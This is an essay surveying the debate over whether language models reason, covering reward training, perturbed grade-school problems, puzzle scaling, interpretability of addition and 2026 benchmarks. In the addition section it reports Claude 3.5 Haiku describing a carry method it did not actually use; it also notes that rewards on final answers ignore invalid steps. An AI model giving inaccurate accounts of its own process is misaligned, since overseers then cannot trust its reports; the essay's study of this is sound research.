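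In one example from Floridi and colleagues, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, then picks the battery as the more likely cause. Floridi and colleagues say that the model has learned how people write such explanations, including the habit of ending with the most likely cause, and that it hasn't weighed the two hypotheses.

Part of their case is that the model's internal process is entirely statistical. But they also say that Bayesian networks effectively perform inference to the best explanation when they diagnose a disease by calculating the most probable cause of a patient's symptoms. So working with probabilities can't disqualify a system from reasoning. The relevant difference is that the Bayesian network assigns probabilities to diseases, while a language model assigns them to words.

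Even this difference may be superficial. Mohammadpour and Franke trained small transformers that also assigned probabilities only to tokens, yet used an internal estimate of a hidden common cause to make several predictions. Training on tokens therefore doesn't rule out such an estimate, though this result doesn't show that a chatbot has one for a car battery.

Floridi and colleagues are more convincing about verification. Unlike a scientist, a language model without tools proposes hypotheses but doesn't test them. It also tends to offer an explanation where a careful person would ask for more information, which they call "over-abduction". They add that a reasoning model's hidden notes are still generated text, so the notes don't provide an outside check.

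### Three meanings of "reasoning"

People in this debate use "reasoning" in at least three ways. It can mean producing valid output, so that the conclusion follows from the premises. It can mean doing so reliably, including when someone rewords the problem, which is what ε and δ measure. It can also mean following a rule, so that the steps of the computation correspond to the steps of the argument.

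Reliable output doesn't establish that the process behind it follows rules. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, whose programmers had stored a sensible answer to everything anyone might say to it. Most philosophers agree that it wouldn't be intelligent, although its answers would be as good as a person's. A Blockhead version of the proof checker would store the correct verdict for every text of up to 1,000 characters. It would be the same Markov kernel as the real checker, with the same ε and δ.

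| | Valid output | Reliable under rewording | Rule-following process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Højer | Often | Not guaranteed, and often absent in tests | No |
| Shanahan | Often | Not guaranteed | Possible, but someone would have to find it |
| Floridi and colleagues | Often, in the best models | No | No, unless engineers add one |
| Millière and Buckner | Yes, and sometimes original | A question for experiments | A question for experiments inside the model |
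| Futrell and Mahowald (on grammar) | Yes | Not always in the way people are | Abstract structure, but probably no tidy algorithm |
| Rothschild | Yes | No stated view | Looks more like reasoning than like conditioning |

Nobody in the table denies that language models often produce valid output. The argument from training supports the doubts about reliability, because fitting text doesn't guarantee consistency. But it doesn't support a flat "no" in the last column, because networks trained on the same objective can compute their answers in different ways.

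It is also unclear what evidence would change Højer's mind. He says that measuring ε and δ would show only how stable the kernel is, so he might still call what the model does inference even if it scored perfectly. Shanahan, by contrast, says he would be persuaded by a mechanism inside the model that is faithful to logic.

### Do people meet the same standard?

Højer refers to the principle of invariance, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman discussed in their work on rational choice. As he summarises it, biases and fallacies should not affect a rational decision-maker. This is a standard for ideal rationality, and he doesn't measure people against it.

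The other authors suggest that people would fall short. Floridi and colleagues say that people are vulnerable to fallacies too, although they can learn to recognise them, and that scientists have often proposed elegant explanations that turned out to be false. Futrell and Mahowald add that many of the brain's computations are approximate, and that anyone who requires a circuit that carries out a rule exactly won't find one in a brain either.

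People may also learn by gradually correcting errors, as language models do. Rothschild cites evidence that dopamine signals in mammals' brains track errors in predicting rewards, much as a common AI learning method does. If people learn to reason this way, then training by gradual error correction does not rule out reasoning. Rothschild leaves open how closely human learning resembles AI training.

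If reasoning requires ε and δ to be zero, then people don't reason. If they only need to be small, we have to measure them in each system rather than infer them from how it learned.

Floridi and colleagues think people still differ from language models in having safeguards such as new evidence, experiments and debate. Shanahan points out that people can look for themselves, consult a book or argue with others. But most of these safeguards lie outside the individual reasoner. A fair comparison would therefore test a person who has books and critics against a language model that can search for evidence and run a proof checker, or test both without help.

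## What do current models' results show about how they reach answers?

The argument from log loss doesn't apply to the later stage of training that rewards correct answers. Leading models also write out intermediate steps and can often run programs, so a correct answer may depend on the trained network, the written steps or a program.

### Rewards for answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several attempts at a problem and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the final number with a known answer or running the model's code on test cases. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reports that the openly available DeepSeek-R1 showed this method could match o1, an early OpenAI "reasoning model"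 (a model that writes a long series of steps before it answers).

In the earlier example, where 10% of writers draw an invalid conclusion, a model with minimal log loss gives the valid conclusion a probability p of 0.9. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for the valid conclusion and 0 for the invalid one, the expected reward is p, so training pushes p towards 1.

How strongly this method pushes a model toward the right answer depends on how often the model already succeeds. If p is the probability of success, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of success is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about one in a million when p is one in a million. At that same p, log loss on an example that shows the right answer would have a slope of almost 1 in magnitude. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, so this method relies on earlier training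 to produce the first successes.

Researchers dispute whether training models with rewards creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. One test gives a model many attempts at a problem and checks whether at least one is right. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts will get at least one right answer in 64 attempts 96% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues gave models with and without reasoning training the same total number of tokens. The two kinds did about equally well on MATH-500, an established set of problems, but the reasoning models did better on a 2024 mathematics contest, and their lead was larger on the 2025 one. The newer contest may have been harder, or fewer of its answers may have leaked into the training data. People scored higher on the 2025 contest, which makes leaked answers a plausible explanation.

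The reward usually depends only on the final answer. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that this reward doesn't depend on whether the written steps are valid, and they cite evidence that training on steps that make no sense can still improve performance. An attempt with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a flawless one, though it would get none if the checker were a program that verifies every line of a proof.

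### What written steps add

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before it outputs a token. If it writes out an intermediate result and reads it back, it gets another pass through all the layers. *Think Fast* (2026) measured what leading models can do without writing out intermediate results. On questions where each lookup gives the item to look up next, the best models could reliably follow a chain of five or six lookups.

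Extra text sometimes helped even when it added no new information. On a test about a character's beliefs, repeating the question raised GPT-5.4's normalised score from 22% to between 36% and 43%, but it didn't help GPT-4o.

Written steps can also preserve information that the model would otherwise lose. Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026) study this in *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws*, using an artificial language generated from a tree. The top node gets a random colour, and every node below it gets a random colour different from its parent's. Only the bottom row appears in the text, so the upper levels are hidden states.

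With three colours, a node that has both red and blue children must be green. If each node has four children, they include both of their possible colours 7/8 of the time, so the text usually determines the colours one level up, and often those further up.

A model that can use only the latest part of its text can still write each small branch correctly. But the top nodes of four neighbouring branches may be red, blue, green and red, which leaves no colour for the node above them, and even this one clash makes the whole text invalid. If the model chose those four colours independently, all three colours would appear 44% of the time.

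Gaitonde and colleagues prove that, with many colours and enough children per node, a model with limited context and no working memory will almost always produce an invalid text. Without working memory, a model needs context proportional to the length of the text, n. With a working memory it can read and rewrite, about log n bits of memory are enough, because it only has to remember its position and the colours along the path from the top of the tree.

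In a tree with six levels below the top, the text consists of 4,096 colours and takes about 6,500 bits to store. The path takes about 22 bits, because each level needs two bits for the position and 1.6 for the colour. A seventh level would make the text four times as long but add fewer than four bits to the path.

The researchers trained transformers on texts of this size. Those with small contexts and no memory almost never wrote a valid text, while those that periodically wrote down the memory almost always did. In a second artificial language, where each node tends to copy its parent's symbol, a transformer with a memory and a context of 64 tokens closely matched the overall statistics of texts with 6,561 symbols.

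The notes in these experiments record the hidden state of the process that generated the text, which is much closer to the mechanism than a list of recent symbols. But the researchers put the correct notes into the training data, as in the parity experiments with supervised steps. They showed that a small written state is enough, but they did not show that a model would discover what to write down.

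Tools can provide memory too. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), networks learned to use an external memory on logic problems with up to 10 linked nodes, then solved problems with 1,000. They generalised less well on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the solution's length grows exponentially with the number of disks.

### New numbers in old school problems

Researchers at Apple published two well-known critiques of language models' reasoning. The first, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates and filled each with 50 new combinations of names and numbers. It also included versions with two extra conditions and versions with a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models tested.

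| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They took the variation in a model's score across the 50 sets of new problems as further evidence. But Gemma2-9b-it's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, less than the 4.1 points expected if it had answered each question correctly with an independent probability of 79.1%. The variation therefore adds little evidence beyond the fact that the model got a fifth of the answers wrong.

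The drop from the original problems to the new ones is also weaker evidence than it first seemed. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight models showed a significant change, and in four of those the change was no longer significant after accounting for the larger numbers in the new problems.

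Długosz and colleagues then asked the eight models to write a short program for each problem and had a computer run it. For Phi-2, the drop disappeared, which suggests that it had chosen the right steps but made arithmetic mistakes. Learned patterns seemed to be the sole explanation in only two models. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in a later version of their paper that their results aren't statistically significant under a different test that other researchers prefer.

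These objections don't show that the models reason, since a small sample can hide a real drop. Długosz and colleagues left out the versions with extra conditions and irrelevant statements, where the drops were much larger. The models they tested were also small and old, each with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

### Irrelevant and impossible statements

In one problem with an irrelevant statement, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another problem, o1-preview used last year's lower prices to calculate what someone should pay now.

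Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so using all the numbers usually leads to the right answer. The models' mistakes fit well with the explanation that they learned this statistical pattern. Showing them eight solved versions of the same problem that lacked the irrelevant statement didn't generally help.

Irrelevant sentences have little effect on newer models' scores on the same 100 problems. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added such sentences in varying amounts and gave more weight to the heavily altered problems in scoring. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 97% on the altered problems, compared with 98% on the originals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 94%. The older GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68%. The added sentences differed from those Mirzadeh and colleagues used, so they may have been less misleading.

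Golsefid also changed problems so that they had no answer. The four models noticed missing information in 92–95% of cases. But when a problem had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini objected in only 7–8% of cases and otherwise mostly calculated a number. The models were told to give a number, which may have discouraged objections, but they still noticed missing information under the same instructions.

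Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four at arithmetic, detected 47% of the impossible premises, so skill at solving problems and skill at recognising impossible ones don't always go together. Rewarding a model for correct answers to solvable problems doesn't reward it for checking whether a problem makes sense. None of the four models dates from 2026. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, judged all the replies to the impossible problems, including its own.

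### Puzzles with more and more moves

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, the second critique from Apple, Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models four puzzles, each in increasingly large versions. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

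Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, failures began at around eight disks. Near that point the models started to write fewer tokens, although most were well below their token limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

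But accuracy can collapse without a sudden loss of ability, because the chance of making at least one error grows with the length of the solution. In the table, each move is assumed to have an independent 0.27% chance of error.

| Disks | Moves | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.002% |

Errors in execution would also explain why giving the models the solution method didn't help, since the Tower of Hanoi is a famous puzzle and they probably knew the method already. But a constant error rate can't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks but before the fiftieth move with twelve, which suggests that the size of the task made each move less reliable.

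Some critics attributed the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to the 64,000-token limit. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates that each move takes about ten tokens. At that rate, listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so failures with 13 or more disks are not evidence of poor reasoning. But the list for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit probably doesn't explain failures there unless the model used most of its tokens on preliminary notes.

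Another puzzle, River Crossing, had a more serious flaw. Pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that no solution exists for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted these unsolvable puzzles as failures by the models. The flaw doesn't account for all the failures, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which is solvable in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing, which would explain why they did worse on it than on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with much longer solutions.

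These puzzles test whether a model can apply a method to larger cases without making a mistake, not whether it can find the method. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for two of the puzzles and has them report the new position after every move, so it can distinguish choosing the wrong move from losing track of the pieces.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

A test that scores only answers will miss faulty steps. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) therefore asked GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano to judge 256 syllogisms and, if possible, draw a circle diagram for each. When the syllogisms used ordinary words, GPT-5 judged 255 correctly but gave a wrong explanation for 16 of those. GPT-5-nano judged 250 correctly but gave a wrong explanation for 90. These figures suggest that the larger model explains its correct judgements considerably better, although the paper reports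 no significant improvement.

When a diagram is wrong, the model may still have reached its judgement properly and then drawn the diagram badly, so the error doesn't prove that it guessed. But the model can't have based its judgement on that diagram.

Proofs test reasoning more strictly than final answers do. In one task from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models received proofs with a gap and had to fill it or recognise that it couldn't be filled. GPT-5 succeeded in 49% of cases and the later GPT-5.2 in 61%, each with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Newer models are getting better at producing valid steps as well as correct final answers, but they were still far from reliable on this task.

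### How language models add two numbers

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out how it reaches an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One pathway estimates the sum, and another works out the last digit from the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

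Schools don't teach people to add by combining a rough estimate with the last digit, but this method can be exact. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in a given digit, so the last digit settles the answer if the estimate is off by no more than four. Larger errors can make the method fail, and they become more likely with longer numbers unless the estimate's relative error shrinks.

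When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the last digits and carrying the 1, which is how people explain addition in the text it learned from. That method works, but the model had used a different one.

Nikankin and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar patchwork in several openly available models. Many neurons responded to simple patterns, such as an input or the result falling within a certain range. Each pattern only made some answers more likely, and many of them together produced the correct one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", the term Lin and colleagues also used for Othello-GPT.

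These findings are about answers a model gives in a single pass. A model that writes out a long multiplication can follow the school method in its written steps while using such heuristics to compute each one. Whether the whole calculation follows a rule then depends on how reliable the heuristics are and whether the model uses what it wrote.

### Benchmarks and proofs in 2026

The newest models get much higher scores, but each result bears on a different part of the question. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, is the least informative. An OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A high score could therefore partly reflect memory. The audit also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that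 at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Because scores can be too high or too low, the benchmark gives only weak evidence of correct output and even weaker evidence of transfer to new tasks.

In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). This is strong evidence that the model can correctly answer problems far harder than those in GSM8K. It is also evidence of transfer if the problems and close variants were absent from training. Since the score depends on final answers, it doesn't show whether every step was valid or how the network found the solution.

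ARC-AGI-3 tests transfer more directly, because a model has to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave by acting in them. The best score in March 2026 was about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for Astra from the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

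The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models. The gap between the two scores shows how much a result can depend on what information a model keeps available, as it did in the artificial language with coloured trees. Both scores are good evidence that the system as a whole can cope with new rules, but they don't show whether the network represents those rules internally or relies on a large collection of heuristics together with good notes.

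In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. A proof that passes is valid however the model found it, so it is better evidence of valid steps than a score for final answers. Proofs of new results also can't be copies of published ones, although their methods may be familiar. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the results without machine-checked proofs could contain errors.

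Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that this statement matches the one in the manuscript. A collection of finished manuscripts also gives no error rate, because it leaves out failed attempts. A valid proof needn't resemble the search that led to it. A model could try many unpromising ideas, guided by loose associations, and keep the one that Lean accepts. Researchers would need the failed attempts and access to the model's activations to tell such a search from one that follows logical rules throughout, and OpenAI hasn't released the model.
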